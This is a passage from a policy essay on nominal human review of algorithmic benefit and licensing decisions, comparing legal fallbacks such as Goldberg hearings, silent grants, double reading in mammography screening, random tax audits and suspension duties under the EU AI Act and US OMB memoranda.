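Lawmakers could also adopt engineers' practice of testing people and machines together. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) warns against multiplying a model's accuracy by an assumed rate of human correction, because reviewers' performance depends on factors such as workload and incentives. In *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act*, Levitina (2024) wants organisations to treat the algorithm and the reviewer as parts of one decision process and to keep assessing whether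 the human control works.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act partly addresses ineffective human review by requiring developers of high-risk systems to make effective oversight possible, including by helping reviewers stay aware of automation bias. But reviewers' awareness of the bias doesn't show what share of errors they catch. *Automation bias in the AI Act* also finds that the Act's focus on developers does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. For example, developers can't increase the number of staff at a benefits office that uses their system.

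In the 2026 article, Caputo proposes a larger change for American courts, called "deference to audit". An agency would keep a dossier on each AI system, covering its tests, monitoring and changes, and whether human reviewers use their discretion in practice. If the agency met the audit standards and had independent verification, courts would presume the technical part of its decision was reasonable. Challengers could still win by identifying a specific flaw.

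The proposal would make agencies earn the presumption that the board member in *Albathani* received automatically. It would also give them a reason to test their reviewers, if the audit standard required a catch rate. The danger is that agencies could use a good average to answer an individual complaint. A claimant without a lawyer may be unable to find a flaw in a technical dossier, and the system's success with other people is no evidence about this claimant's payslips. Caputo accepts that the proposal will fail if audit costs grow as fast as the systems' complexity, because the dossier would then only add paperwork.

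AI safety researchers could borrow administrative law's requirement to justify value choices in public. When an engineer sets the average harm of a wrong decision at £300, that figure determines which claims a person sees. It may rest on an unstated judgement that wrongly refusing rent money is no worse than wrongly paying it. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* argues that evidence about performance can't determine how much each kind of error matters. For a public agency, elected politicians or officials answerable to them should make that choice, and claimants should be able to dispute it.

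AI safety procedures could also let individuals start an investigation. A monthly test can miss a rare error that one claimant understands well, such as a system reading a repaid loan as income. But copying legal procedure for every approval would use up the attention reviewers need for dangerous cases. A programmer who had to write reasons for each of several hundred harmless commands would probably start pasting them.

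## What should happen to a case that nobody really reviewed?

When a trigger shows that a reviewer approved a refusal without opening the payslips, the imaginary benefits agency knows that the review was nominal, but not whether the refusal was wrong. It has to decide what happens to the claimant in the meantime and who looks at the claim next. Some fallbacks settle only one of these questions, so an agency often has to combine two.

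### Delaying the effect

The agency can delay a decision for a fixed time. New York City did this with decisions to stop welfare payments in the late 1960s, under a procedure the U.S. Supreme Court described in *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970). A caseworker who doubted that a recipient still qualified discussed it with them, then recommended to a supervisor that payments stop. If the supervisor agreed, the recipient got a letter with the reasons and had seven days to ask a higher official to review the file. The city kept paying until that official had decided.

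Such a delay protects people who are about to lose some or all of a payment. It costs the agency about a week's payment for each person who no longer qualifies. It doesn't help new claimants, who have no payment to keep and only wait longer. If the trigger flagged 1,000 of the month's 10,000 files, 5% of those recommendations were wrong, and the agency held them all, 950 people would wait for a decision that was already right. The agency would do better to hold only decisions that stop or cut a payment.

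A delay achieves nothing unless someone uses the time to read the file. Without that review, an agency could wait a week, send the same letter and record the delay as a safeguard. Delay can also hurt other people, for example when a bank gives a suspected fraudster seven days' warning before it freezes an account.

### Keeping the existing position until a hearing

Welfare recipients in New York City argued that the city's procedure was inadequate because they could not speak to the official who made the final decision. The Supreme Court agreed and held that recipients must have the chance of a hearing before their payments stop. Someone who qualifies for welfare and loses it may have nothing to live on while they wait, and having to look for food leaves them little time to contest the decision. The Court accepted that the state would bear the cost of mistaken payments until the hearing,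 because it would probably never recover the money from people who turned out not to qualify.

The hearing can be informal, but the recipient must be able to give evidence in person, question opposing witnesses and bring a lawyer. The official in charge must not have taken part in the original decision, must rely only on the rules and the evidence at the hearing, and should give reasons for the decision. Questioning witnesses would expose many nominal reviews, because a caseworker who never opened the payslips could not answer questions about them.

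New York already offered a fuller hearing after payments stopped. Its rules required that hearing within ten working days of a request and a decision within twelve more, but officials admitted that they did not meet these deadlines. An agency that stops payments first saves money for as long as it is late. The interim rule of continuing payments also gives the agency a reason to hurry, because delay then costs it money.

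Recipients can exploit the rule by requesting a hearing they expect to lose. Justice Hugo Black objected in his dissent that the state would have to keep paying even people who had committed deliberate fraud. He also predicted that if the government couldn't easily stop paying someone, it would investigate every applicant exhaustively before it started, and needy people would wait longer or never receive anything. Black had no data to support this, and the majority thought that prompt hearings and skilful use of staff would limit the cost. But the incentive he described is real, and an agency that uses this fallback should watch its waiting times for new claims.

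The right in *Goldberg* also depends on the recipient asking for a hearing. An agency that already knows nobody reviewed the case shouldn't wait for a request. The Court also recognised that officials may sometimes act first and hold the hearing later, as when they seize food that is unfit to eat. The same reasoning applies to a firearms licence, because if police have evidence that the holder is dangerous, leaving the licence in force lets that person keep the gun.

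### Letting a missed deadline decide

In some countries, the law determines the outcome of a request when an official fails to answer it, a rule lawyers call administrative silence. Spain's general law on administrative procedure, *Ley 39/2015, de 1 de octubre, del Procedimiento Administrativo Común* (2015), sets a limit of three months where no other rule fixes one. If the authority has not notified the applicant of a decision by the deadline, the applicant can treat the request as granted, unless another law provides otherwise. The authority must still issue a decision, but that decision can only confirm the grant.

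An authority's silence counts as a refusal in some fields, including activities that could damage the environment and claims for compensation from public authorities. A silent refusal lets the applicant appeal, and the authority can still grant the request later. Outside those fields, the applicant wins if the authority also fails to answer an administrative appeal against a silent refusal.

Italy also makes exceptions to its rule that silence grants a request. Course slides from the University of Teramo list cultural heritage, the environment, health, national defence and public security among them. These exceptions protect third parties, who would otherwise bear the risk of an official's inaction. An official's failure to act on an application should not leave someone living beside a polluting workshop or allow an applicant to get a gun.

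Rules that grant an application automatically when the agency misses its deadline don't cover nominal review, because a refusal that nobody thought about still meets the deadline. They could even encourage it, since an official with 40 files due on Friday can avoid 40 automatic grants by accepting whatever the system recommends. To use silence as a fallback, the agency would have to provide that only a real review meets the deadline. In Spain, the authority can also avoid the deadline by suspending it while an applicant supplies missing documents. Applicants can exploit the rule too, by submitting more requests than an office can answer in time.

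Even for benefits, a permanent grant can be too generous. Suppose the agency's system recommends 2,000 refusals a month, 250 of them wrongly, and nobody reviews any of them. Granting all 2,000 would help 250 people who qualify and pay 1,750 who don't. Paying only claimants in urgent need, and only until somebody reads the file, would cost much less. These payments would also be easier to end than a Spanish silent grant, which the authority can't simply replace with a refusal.

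Authorities may also have little time to correct a bad grant. The Italian Parliament's *Legge 2 dicembre 2025, n. 182* (2025) cut a time limit from twelve months to six in the rules on authorities annulling their own decisions. This gives applicants more certainty but leaves less time to discover that nobody checked the application.

### Deciding again from scratch

An independent re-decision is the most direct remedy, because it supplies the judgement that was missing. *Goldberg* partly meets this standard by requiring an official who did not make the first decision. However, that official still knows that the welfare department wants to stop the payments. In an independent re-decision, the official would not know this.

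If only refusals go to a second official, that official can tell that each claim was refused. To hide the first outcome, the agency can mix in some grants, and it should remove the risk score, the draft letter and any notes that repeat them. Otherwise, the second official can save time by guessing the first answer and copying it.

The new decision should replace the old one, even where careful officials could disagree, because the first reviewer never formed a view to weigh against it. The case is harder when someone has already received a payment and the second official finds that they did not qualify. If the claimant was honest and has spent the money, the agency should normally apply the new decision only to future payments, so that the claimant does not have to pay for the agency's failure to check.

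A new review may take only ten minutes per file, but the wait depends on the queue, and moving these files to the front delays everyone else's. Unless the agency suspends the original decision, any error in it affects the claimant until the new decision arrives.

### Two readers and an arbiter

Breast-screening programmes routinely use a second reader because even a careful radiologist misses some cancers. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* describes the German system, in which two radiologists interpret each mammogram independently and a consensus conference or arbitration may follow. Their work is similar to a benefits reviewer's, since they read hundreds of images a week and most show no sign of cancer. Even with two readers, the German programme detected only about 70% of cancers between 2011 and 2016, according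 to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*.

A Swedish trial called MASAI tested whether AI could reduce the need for a second reader. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard double reading or to AI-supported screening. In the AI group, software gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas on the images. One radiologist read the examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10.

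The review *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that AI support reduced radiologists' reading workload by 44.2% and increased the number of cancers they found. The latest follow-up, *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026), also counted interval cancers, which are those diagnosed between screening rounds or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening.

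| Result | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers that screening found | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer whom screening correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Gommers and colleagues designed the follow-up to check that AI support did not increase interval cancers by more than 20%. The rate was 12% lower with AI, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher. The upper end is just within the 20% limit, so the AI passed the test, but the interval also includes no change, so the apparent fall could be due to chance.

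Screening with AI found about 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but there were only about 0.2 fewer interval cancers. Radiologists might have found some of the extra cancers at the next screening anyway, and others might never have caused harm. In the position paper *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel interprets the results more hopefully, because most of the extra cancers were small and invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes.

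MASAI is good evidence that a screening programme doesn't need to give every case the same human attention. However, its rule gives the least attention to cancers the software fails to recognise. In Norwegian data, *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* found that the version used in MASAI gave the top score to 87.1% of cancers found at screening, but to only 45.0% of interval cancers. More than half of the interval cancers would have had only one reader under MASAI's rule, although some may not have been visible to anyone. A benefits agency that let its system choose which files get a second reader would also give the least attention to the problems its system misses.

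The trial also didn't test what happens when readers stop judging. If both approve everything, they never disagree, so the arbiter never sees a case. Another Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD, used a design that could help. AI acted as a third reader whose results the radiologists could not see. If its risk score was high enough, the examination went to the consensus conference even when neither radiologist had selected it. The three readers together did better than the usual two.

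Double reading happens before the patient gets a result, so fewer wrong answers go out. But everyone waits for the second reading, and the radiologist has less time for other patients. Readers can undermine double reading by looking at a colleague's answer, or by agreeing to avoid another meeting. An office that already has nominal reviewers should therefore hide each reader's answer from the other and test both readers with seeded cases.

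### Calling the decision automated

The agency can also tell the claimant that no human made the decision, and provide the safeguards that apply to solely automated decisions. UK law now allows this for most decisions. Under the GDPR, an agency with no legal basis for automated decisions would have to decide the case again, because relabelling the decision as automated wouldn't make it lawful.

Relabelling is quick and honest, but a wrong decision stands until the claimant objects. Suppose a clear letter persuaded half of the 250 wrongly refused claimants to appeal, up from one in twenty. Even if every appeal succeeded, 125 people would still have the wrong decision. An agency could also use the label to save money by dropping its reviewers and putting the notice where few people read it. Relabelling doesn't protect third parties either, because an applicant who wrongly receives a firearms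 licence has no reason to contest it.

### Correction under the Platform Work Directive

The EU's Platform Work Directive (*Directive (EU) 2024/2831 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2024) does not allow this solution for the most serious decisions about people who work through apps. It requires a human to make any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account. The directive doesn't specify how much thought the human must give the decision, so a platform could still try to meet the requirement with a nominal review.

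If a system made or supported the decision, the platform must give the worker written reasons no later than the day a suspension takes effect. It must also provide a contact person with the training and authority to discuss the decision. The worker can request a review, and the platform must send a precise written reply within two weeks of the request. If the decision infringed the worker's rights, the platform must correct it within two weeks of making it, or offer compensation if it can't be corrected. The platform must also prevent similar decisions in future, if necessary by changing the system or no longer using it.

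Read literally, the two time limits can require a platform to correct a mistaken decision before its reply to a request for review is due. If a platform suspends a courier on 1 March and the courier asks for a review on 6 March, the platform has until 20 March to reply but only until 15 March to correct the suspension.

The courier bears the loss during those weeks, because the directive does not require the platform to keep the account open. Mistakes may be common. *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026) cites a Human Rights Watch survey of platform workers in Texas in which nearly a third said an algorithm had deactivated them at least once. Nearly half of those workers were later cleared of wrongdoing. Leaving every account open would shift some of the risk to customers, which is hard to justify if a passenger has accused a driver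 of assault.

The rules on human review don't require a different reviewer, so a platform could ask whoever signed the suspension to look again. They also exclude workers who count as "business users" under another EU law, which could leave out some self-employed people. But courts must be able to order a platform to disclose relevant evidence, including confidential information, so a courier could obtain a log showing that the reviewer spent five seconds on the case. Data protection authorities can also impose fines up to the GDPR's upper limit.

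Many workers can't use these rights yet. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to put the directive into national law, but only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia met the deadline, according to a Hungarian news report based on EUobserver's count (Haász, 2026, *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre*). About ten other countries had finished consultations or published plans. Bulgaria, Czechia and Sweden had adopted parts of the directive, and Malta and Cyprus already had laws giving platform workers an employment status.

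Just before the deadline, Simet and Bacciarelli counted eight countries, including Germany and Denmark, that had not even published a draft. *Employees without Employers* (Bronowicka and Kocher, 2026) reported in November that Germany's upper house had recently asked the government for one. A directive generally can't be enforced directly against a private company, so couriers in the late countries must rely on the GDPR and existing national law for now.

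### Matching the fallback to the decision

A default that favours the applicant works best when waiting would hurt the applicant badly and a mistaken grant would do little harm to other people. Benefit claims often meet both conditions, but a firearms licence does not, because granting one by mistake could seriously harm others. The table applies the same reasoning to other decisions, for cases where the first review was nominal and someone competent can look at the case soon.

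| Decision | Can a mistake be undone? | How urgent is it? | Who is harmed by a mistake? | Suitable fallback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stopping an existing benefit | Arrears can be paid, but an eviction is hard to reverse | Very urgent for the recipient | The recipient if payments stop, taxpayers if they continue | Keep paying until an independent re-decision, with a hearing if the facts are in dispute |
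| Refusing a new benefit claim | Partly, through back payments | Urgent if the claimant has no other income | The claimant | Fast independent re-decision, with a temporary payment in urgent cases |
| Routine permit with little effect on neighbours | Usually | Moderately urgent | Mainly the applicant, through delay | Grant the permit if no real review takes place by the deadline |
| New firearms licence | Not if someone is shot | Seldom urgent | The public | No licence until an independent re-decision |
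| Withdrawing a firearms licence on evidence of danger | The holder can get the weapon back | Immediate | The public if police wait, the holder if the evidence is wrong | Remove the weapon first, then hold a prompt hearing |
| Reading a mammogram | A missed cancer may grow | Days or weeks | The patient | Two independent readers and an arbiter before the result goes out |
| Suspending a driver for low ratings | Lost pay can be compensated | Urgent for the driver | The driver | Delay the suspension until a person has decided |
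| Suspending a driver accused of assault | An assault can't be undone, though lost pay can be compensated | Immediate | Passengers, or a wrongly accused driver | A person suspends the account at once, followed by a re-decision within days and compensation if the suspension was wrong |
| Rejecting a job applicant | Seldom, once someone else has the job | Before the employer fills the post | The applicant | Where the law allows, call the rejection automated and let the applicant contest it before the employer appoints anyone |

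## When should the whole system be sampled, restricted or stopped?

Fallbacks for single cases work only while nominal review is the exception. If the benefits agency's reviewers approve everything unread, the trigger should flag every file, and re-deciding them all would take the 1,670 hours that the system was supposed to save. Re-deciding only the most suspicious approvals would probably leave most of the month's 500 errors in place, and another 500 would follow the next month.

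The agency then has to change how it uses the system. It has four main options.

| Step | Trigger | What the agency does |
|---|---|---|
| Random checks | None, because they run from the first day | Re-decides a fixed share of closed files each month without seeing the recommendation |
| Removing one class of decision | Reviewers miss too many seeded errors in that class, or random checks find too many wrong decisions in it | Has people decide that class without a recommendation |
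| Suspension | Reviewers fail two tests in a row across most classes, or managers have banned overrides | Stops using recommendations and keeps existing payments going |
| Reopening past decisions | Evidence that reviews were nominal during an earlier period | Re-decides cases from that period, starting with those that still cause harm |

The agency doesn't have to take these steps in order. A ban on overrides justifies immediate suspension, since no further test could show that the reviewers have discretion. The agency may need to reopen past decisions even after it repairs the system, because the repair doesn't help people who were refused earlier.

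The agency should decide what counts as "too many" before it starts using the system, because a manager with a backlog will usually find a reason to wait for another test. If the agency first published a justification for the system, as Green proposes, it has presumably stated how many errors it expects reviewers to catch and can use that figure as the trigger.

### Random checks in German tax offices

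Germany requires random checks by statute. Its rules on fully automated tax assessment took effect on 1 January 2017, according to the book chapter *Artificial Intelligence and Taxation*. *Risikomanagement bei der Einkommensteuerveranlagung* (2020), a report by the Rhineland-Palatinate state audit office, explains how the process works for income tax. A program looks for signs of risk in each return, such as a figure far from last year's. If it finds none, the tax office can issue the assessment without any official reading the return. Otherwise, the program gives an official a list of points to check, and the official normally checks only those.

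Section 88(5) of the German Fiscal Code calls such a program a risk management system and sets four minimum requirements. In the English translation in LawEuro's *I. General. 3rd Subchapter. Taxation principles, evidence*, the system must ensure that:

- random selection picks out "a sufficient number of cases" for comprehensive review by officials
- officials review the cases that the system singles out
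- officials can choose other cases for comprehensive review
- regular reviews establish whether the system is fulfilling its objectives.

The random cases can reveal errors that the program isn't designed to detect. Officials can also choose cases themselves using what they know, for example that one local employer often issues wrong wage certificates. The statute requires sampling, but it doesn't say how many cases are sufficient, what a comprehensive review involves or what must happen if the results are bad. The authorities must keep the system's details secret where publication could endanger lawful and consistent taxation. This secrecy makes the filter harder to evade but also makes the checks harder for outsiders to assess.

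Rhineland-Palatinate cut the share of income tax cases it selects at random from 3% to 2%, the figure in other states, starting with the 2018 tax year. That is about 26,000 of its more than 1.3 million assessments a year. The auditors examined 488 randomly selected assessments and found defects in 293, or 60%. A defect could be a mistake that might affect the tax or a failure to establish the facts, so the tax bills in these cases were not necessarily wrong. Officials had made enquiries in only one case in five and had skipped checks as simple as the distance from home to work, even where the taxpayer's details looked doubtful.

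The officials checked the randomly selected cases no more thoroughly than cases where they only had to work through the program's list. The review meant to test the system had itself become largely nominal. Rechnungshof Rheinland-Pfalz notes that auditors in Bavaria and Berlin had found much the same.

Poor checking of the sample can hide the need for further fallback. Suppose 5% of an agency's decisions are wrong, but the people who check its random sample find only 40% of the errors. The agency will measure an error rate of 2% and may conclude that its system is excellent. In Germany, federal and state working groups rely mostly on data from the random cases when they adjust the risk rules, so the auditors worried that unreliable data from one state could affect decisions for the whole country.

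The state tax office replied that officials had handled most of the audited cases before receiving new training and were now changing more returns. The auditors also wanted firmer rules requiring officials to ask for the necessary documents, address problems regardless of the amount involved, and stop treating "credible and plausible" as good enough. They wanted supervisors to sign off these cases too, which would help only if the supervisors read the files, but the tax office said this didn't fit a new national design for approvals.

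Bavaria's finance ministry and audit office had a similar argument about who should check the random cases. ORH's *Risikomanagement bei der Einkommensteuer* (2025), the audit office's follow-up report, records that the ministry rejected special quality teams because there was no evidence across the states that they helped. The auditors answered that such evidence could hardly exist, since only North Rhine-Westphalia had these teams. The ministry chose training instead, and by June 2025 the auditors considered their concerns largely met. But the follow-up reports no new defect rate, so it is weak evidence that training solved the problem.

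The Bavarian dispute also shows why a regular review needs a consequence. Tax offices put taxpayers into risk classes, which help determine how closely officials look at a return. Rechnungshof Rheinland-Pfalz's *Einteilung von Einkommensteuerfällen in Risikoklassen als Bestandteil des Risikomanagements* (2021) had warned that a lack of rules for this sorting endangered equal treatment. The Bavarian auditors went further and recommended that tax offices stop using the classes until someone had established whether they were worth their cost. In March 2024 the tax administration approved a proposal to compare two of the classes, and then had to check whether the comparison was feasible. Section 88(5) would not have obliged it to stop using the classes in the meantime.

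Even a requirement to review flagged cases depends on staff having time to do it. Rechnungshof Baden-Württemberg's *Denkschrift 2024 Beitrag Nr. 13* (2024) examined a different set of electronic check lists and found about 800,000 entries waiting for tax staff in December 2022. Staff had not followed them up sufficiently.

The benefits agency could manage a 2% sample, since re-deciding 200 files a month takes about 33 hours. This should reveal around ten wrong recommendations. With ten errors, the 95% interval for the error rate runs from about 2.7% to 9%, which is narrow enough to detect a sharp fall in accuracy but not a drift in the error rate from 5% to 6%. The agency should give the sample to people who don't normally review the system's recommendations, and include some seeded cases to test whether they are checking properly.

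### A system that may grant but not refuse

If reviewers fail only on some types of decision, the agency can stop using the system for those and keep it for the rest. Refusals are often the best type to remove. US state laws that require a doctor to review medical denials by insurers such as Cigna follow the same idea. Similarly, Germany's income tax program can accept a return but sends doubtful ones to an official.

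The agency's system recommends about 8,000 grants and 2,000 refusals a month. If the agency issues the grants automatically, its two reviewers will have nearly ten minutes for each proposed refusal, instead of just under two minutes for every file. That is enough time for a proper review without hiring anyone. The reviewers should decide without seeing the recommendation, with some proposed grants mixed in, as in an independent re-decision. In the EU, the agency may also need a law that allows the automatic grants.

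This restriction does little good if the person who issues refusals is also a reviewer in name only, as the plaintiffs say Cigna's doctors were. The agency therefore has to keep testing the reviewers who handle refusals. If they fail again when given ten minutes per file, lack of time was not the main problem.

Automatic grants also leave the system's wrong grants uncorrected. Half of the 500 wrong recommendations are grants, so about 250 people a month would receive money they don't qualify for, and they are unlikely to complain. The tax audit in Rhineland-Palatinate also found errors that favoured the public. In the random cases, officials had set tax too low by more than €184,000 and too high by less than €9,000. Those errors were made by people, not the program, but anyone who accepts what taxpayers declare will mostly make errors in the taxpayers' favour. Applicants can also learn which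 details get a claim approved, so random checks need to cover grants as well as refusals.

When a system wrongly grants a benefit, taxpayers share the cost. Letting a system make grants without human review is much worse when a mistake harms an identifiable person. If a council has one empty flat and its system wrongly gives it to one family, the next family on the list has in effect been refused without any human decision. The same objection applies to a licence to run a care home, where a wrong grant could harm the residents. An agency should treat such grants as high-risk and have people decide them.

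### Suspension and the EU AI Act

Suspension is the right step when reviewers are not working properly in any important class of decision, but it needs more preparation than the other steps. At ten minutes a file, the agency's two reviewers could decide about 1,900 cases a month without the system, leaving about 8,000 claimants waiting after the first month. The agency therefore has to arrange in advance which staff it can borrow and who will get a temporary payment.

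The EU's AI Act will require some organisations to be able to stop their AI systems. It classifies systems that help to decide on public benefits, jobs or credit as high-risk. According to *Human Oversight in Automated Decision-Making* (2026), a guide by the law firm DLA Piper, Article 14 requires developers to enable overseers to understand the system's limits, detect anomalies, override or disregard its output, and interrupt it where necessary. The Act describes the means of interruption as a stop button or similar procedure that halts the system in a safe state.

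*Automation bias in the AI Act* points out that Article 14's duty to keep overseers aware of automation bias will be hard to enforce, because someone would have to prove that the bias occurred, and for many decisions nobody knows what an unbiased reviewer would have decided. Seeded cases avoid part of that difficulty, but Article 14 doesn't require them.

Article 26 requires the organisation that uses the system, which the Act calls the deployer, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. If the deployer has reason to think that using the system as instructed may put health, safety or fundamental rights at risk, it must suspend the system and inform the developer and the authorities.

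It is unclear whether nominal review would trigger that duty. The better argument is that it would, because the system was acceptable only if reviewers corrected its errors, so using it without working review puts claimants' rights at risk. The benefits agency could reply that the system performs as the developer promised and is right 95% of the time, and that only the agency's staffing has failed. On that view, the agency has broken its duty to assign suitable people but does not necessarily have to suspend the system. The Act sets no catch rate that would settle the matter. DLA Piper suggests that a contract for such a system should specify what happens if override or error-detection rates point to a systemic problem, who may pause the system, and how quickly. An agency that settles those questions in advance will have a much clearer trigger than the one in Article 26.

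These duties don't apply yet. Amendments that the European Union brought into force on 27 July 2026 set the following dates:

| System | When Articles 14 and 26 apply |
|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III, such as benefits, employment and credit | From 2 December 2027 |
| Safety parts of regulated products, and such products themselves, under Annex I | From 2 August 2028 |
| High-risk systems already in use on those dates | Only if their design later changes significantly |
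| High-risk systems intended for public authorities, even if already in use | By 2 August 2030 at the latest |

A bank that introduces a credit-scoring system in November 2027 and never significantly changes its design could therefore remain exempt from these duties. The benefits agency must eventually comply, but it may have until August 2030 if its system is already running. Until then, it has to rely on data protection law, national law and its own rules.

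### What US federal agencies must do

US federal agencies already have a duty to stop some systems. The main rules are in memorandum M-25-21 from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees agencies for the president. *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda* (Friedler and Selbst, 2026) traces both this memorandum and the Biden administration's earlier one to the decade of advocacy that also produced the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights. The Biden memorandum told agencies to halt uses that did not comply by December 2024. FedScoop, a news site that covers government technology, reported that the new one gave them another year from April 2025.

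The memorandum *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025) applies its strictest rules to "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for a decision with a legal or otherwise significant effect, for example on someone's civil rights or access to government services. Agencies must test such a system before use, assess its impact, monitor it, and train and assess its operators. Someone in the agency who did not help develop the system must review the impact assessment. If a use does not meet the memorandum's minimum practices, the agency must safely discontinue it. The agency also needs a plan to suspend a system that performs badly until it has fixed the problem, and must stop using the system permanently if it can't adequately reduce the risk.

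This is a stronger duty to stop than the one in section 88(5), but it is poorly suited to catching nominal review. The agency decides what level of performance is appropriate, and the memorandum does not require it to measure how many errors its reviewers catch. It could train its staff, monitor the software and comply on paper while the staff approved everything. It could also argue that the reviewers' judgement, not the system's output, is the principal basis for each decision. That argument would be weak if reviewers almost never depart from the output, but the figures needed to check this may not be available outside the agency.

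The exceptions are also wide. Each agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement after deciding in writing that meeting it would increase overall risk or create an unacceptable obstacle to critical operations. The officer must renew the waiver every year, report it to the OMB within 30 days and publish a summary. Limited pilot programmes are exempt if the officer certifies them, though they must still follow the minimum practices where practicable. The memorandum also excludes software that only follows rules written by people. A simple program that matches records and sends out debt notices could therefore fall outside the requirements, even if it harms many people. The memorandum gives the public no rights, so a claimant can't use it to make an agency stop.

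### Reopening past decisions

Stopping a system protects future claimants, but to help earlier ones the agency also has to work out which past decisions it can no longer trust. It can reasonably start from the date the reviewers last passed a test. If nobody ever tested them, it should go back to the system's first day. Regular testing therefore limits the cost of reopening past decisions as well as the number of errors.

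If the benefits agency's reviewers approved every algorithmic decision for three years, about as long as Australia's Robodebt scheme ran, the agency would make 360,000 decisions. Of these, 72,000 would be refusals, about 9,000 of them wrong. Re-deciding all the refusals at ten minutes each would take 12,000 hours, or about seven and a half months for ten people. If a test exposed the problem after three months, the agency would have 6,000 refusals to reopen, about 750 of them wrong, and the same ten people could finish in under three weeks. Old files would probably take longer than ten minutes each, because people move and lose their payslips.

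Robodebt and Michigan's MIDAS system are harder cases than this, because both demanded money from people instead of denying them payments. The government then has to trace and return each payment, and a refund doesn't make up for a missed rent payment or an eviction. In such a scheme, collection should stop first. An agency can pause deductions from wages and tax refunds for everyone before it knows which debts are wrong.

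How an agency should reopen cases depends on the error rate. About 93% of MIDAS's fully automated fraud findings were wrong, so Michigan would do better to cancel them all without reading the files, return the money, and reopen only cases where it has independent evidence of fraud. Of the findings a human had reviewed, 44% were wrong, so cancelling them all would overturn more correct findings than wrong ones. Someone needs to decide those cases again one by one, with collection paused until that is done.

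The agency should reopen cases without waiting for people to apply. It should normally reopen only decisions that went against the person, so that honest recipients don't have to repay money they have spent.

Michigan could have stopped its system earlier with a simple test, provided it acted on the result. The state could have re-decided 20 random fraud findings and agreed to suspend the system if three or more were wrong. Even at the 44% error rate of the human-reviewed findings, this test would fail to trigger a suspension only about once in 800 tries. An office whose findings were wrong 2% of the time would be suspended needlessly about once in 140 tests.

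Targets for debt notices were a bigger obstacle to stopping Robodebt than a lack of knowledge. Managers judged by the number of notices have a strong reason to keep the system running, so someone outside their chain of command should have the power to suspend it. That person also needs to receive the results of random checks directly, before those managers can explain them away.

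## What makes a fallback efficient?

Every fallback uses staff time that could go to other cases. A fallback is efficient if it minimises the cost of reviewing plus the harm from errors that reviewers don't catch. Some rights can't be traded off in this way. If the law guarantees a hearing before payments stop, the agency has to hold one even when an error is very unlikely, so it is looking for the most efficient procedure among the lawful ones.

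American courts weigh similar factors when they decide how much procedure the government owes someone. Under *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), they consider the person's interest, the government's interest and the risk that the procedure will wrongly take something away from the person. The Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS) advises federal agencies on procedure. *Quality Assurance Systems in Agency Adjudication* (Ho, Marcus and Ray, 2021), a draft report for ACUS, argues that the *Mathews* test is best understood as being about the accuracy of the whole system.

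### When is a case worth deciding again?

Let p be the chance that a decision is wrong, r the share of errors that a re-decision catches, H the harm an error does and C the cost of a re-decision. The agency should decide the case again when

p × r × H > C

Suppose an error at the benefits agency does £1,000 of harm, and an independent re-decision costs £40 and catches 90% of errors. The £40 pays for an hour's work, which is enough time to read the file, chase missing documents and call the claimant. A re-decision is then worthwhile if the chance of error is above 40 ÷ (0.9 × 1,000), or about 4.4%.

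The agency makes 10,000 decisions a month, and 500 of them are wrong. It can compare several plans, including one that uses a risk flag to pick out the 2,000 files most likely to contain errors.

| Plan | Cost of reviewing | Errors left | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| No review | £0 | 500 | £500,000 |
| Nominal review of everything, at £2 a file, catching 10% of errors | £20,000 | 450 | £470,000 |
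| Re-decide everything | £400,000 | 50 | £450,000 |
| Re-decide the riskiest 2,000 files, which hold 70% of the errors, and 200 random others | £88,000 | about 182 | about £270,000 |
| The same plan, if the risk flag is no better than chance | £88,000 | 401 | £489,000 |

Re-deciding every file is barely worthwhile, because the average file's 5% chance of error is just above the threshold. Re-deciding only the files flagged as riskiest is much more efficient if the flag works, but less efficient than re-deciding everything if the flag is useless. The flag doesn't have to be very good, since targeting is more efficient as long as the fifth of files flagged as riskiest contains at least 29% of the errors.

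The 200 random files fail the cost rule. Each has about a 1.9% chance of error, so re-deciding them all costs £8,000 and prevents only about £3,400 of harm. The agency pays the £4,600 difference to find out whether its flag works. If the flag works, officials should find three or four errors a month in these files. If it is no better than chance, they should find about nine. One month's count could mislead, but over three months the expected totals are about 10 if the flag works and 27 if it is no better than chance.

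Nominal review is poor value here even at £2 a file. For the 7,800 files that nobody re-decides under the targeted plan, it would cost £15,600 and prevent about £14,600 of harm.

### How well does targeting work in practice?

The US Social Security Administration (SSA) pays disability benefits, but state agencies make the first decision on each claim. A 1980 law required the SSA to review a growing share of favourable decisions, up to 65%, before they took effect. The SSA targeted error-prone cases while the required share was 15% and then 35%, but at 65% it switched to random selection, which was easier to administer.

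GAO's *SSA Could Save Millions by Targeting Reviews of State Disability Decisions* (1990) examined the results for fiscal year 1988. The SSA had reviewed 58% of first-time awards but found only about 40% of the faulty ones, which include awards with inadequate documents. The riskiest 20.6% of awards, ranked by the type of disability and the basis for the decision, held 47.2% of the faults. Reviewing only those would have cost an estimated $8.4 million instead of $13.2 million, and raised the net saving from $55 million to $72 million.

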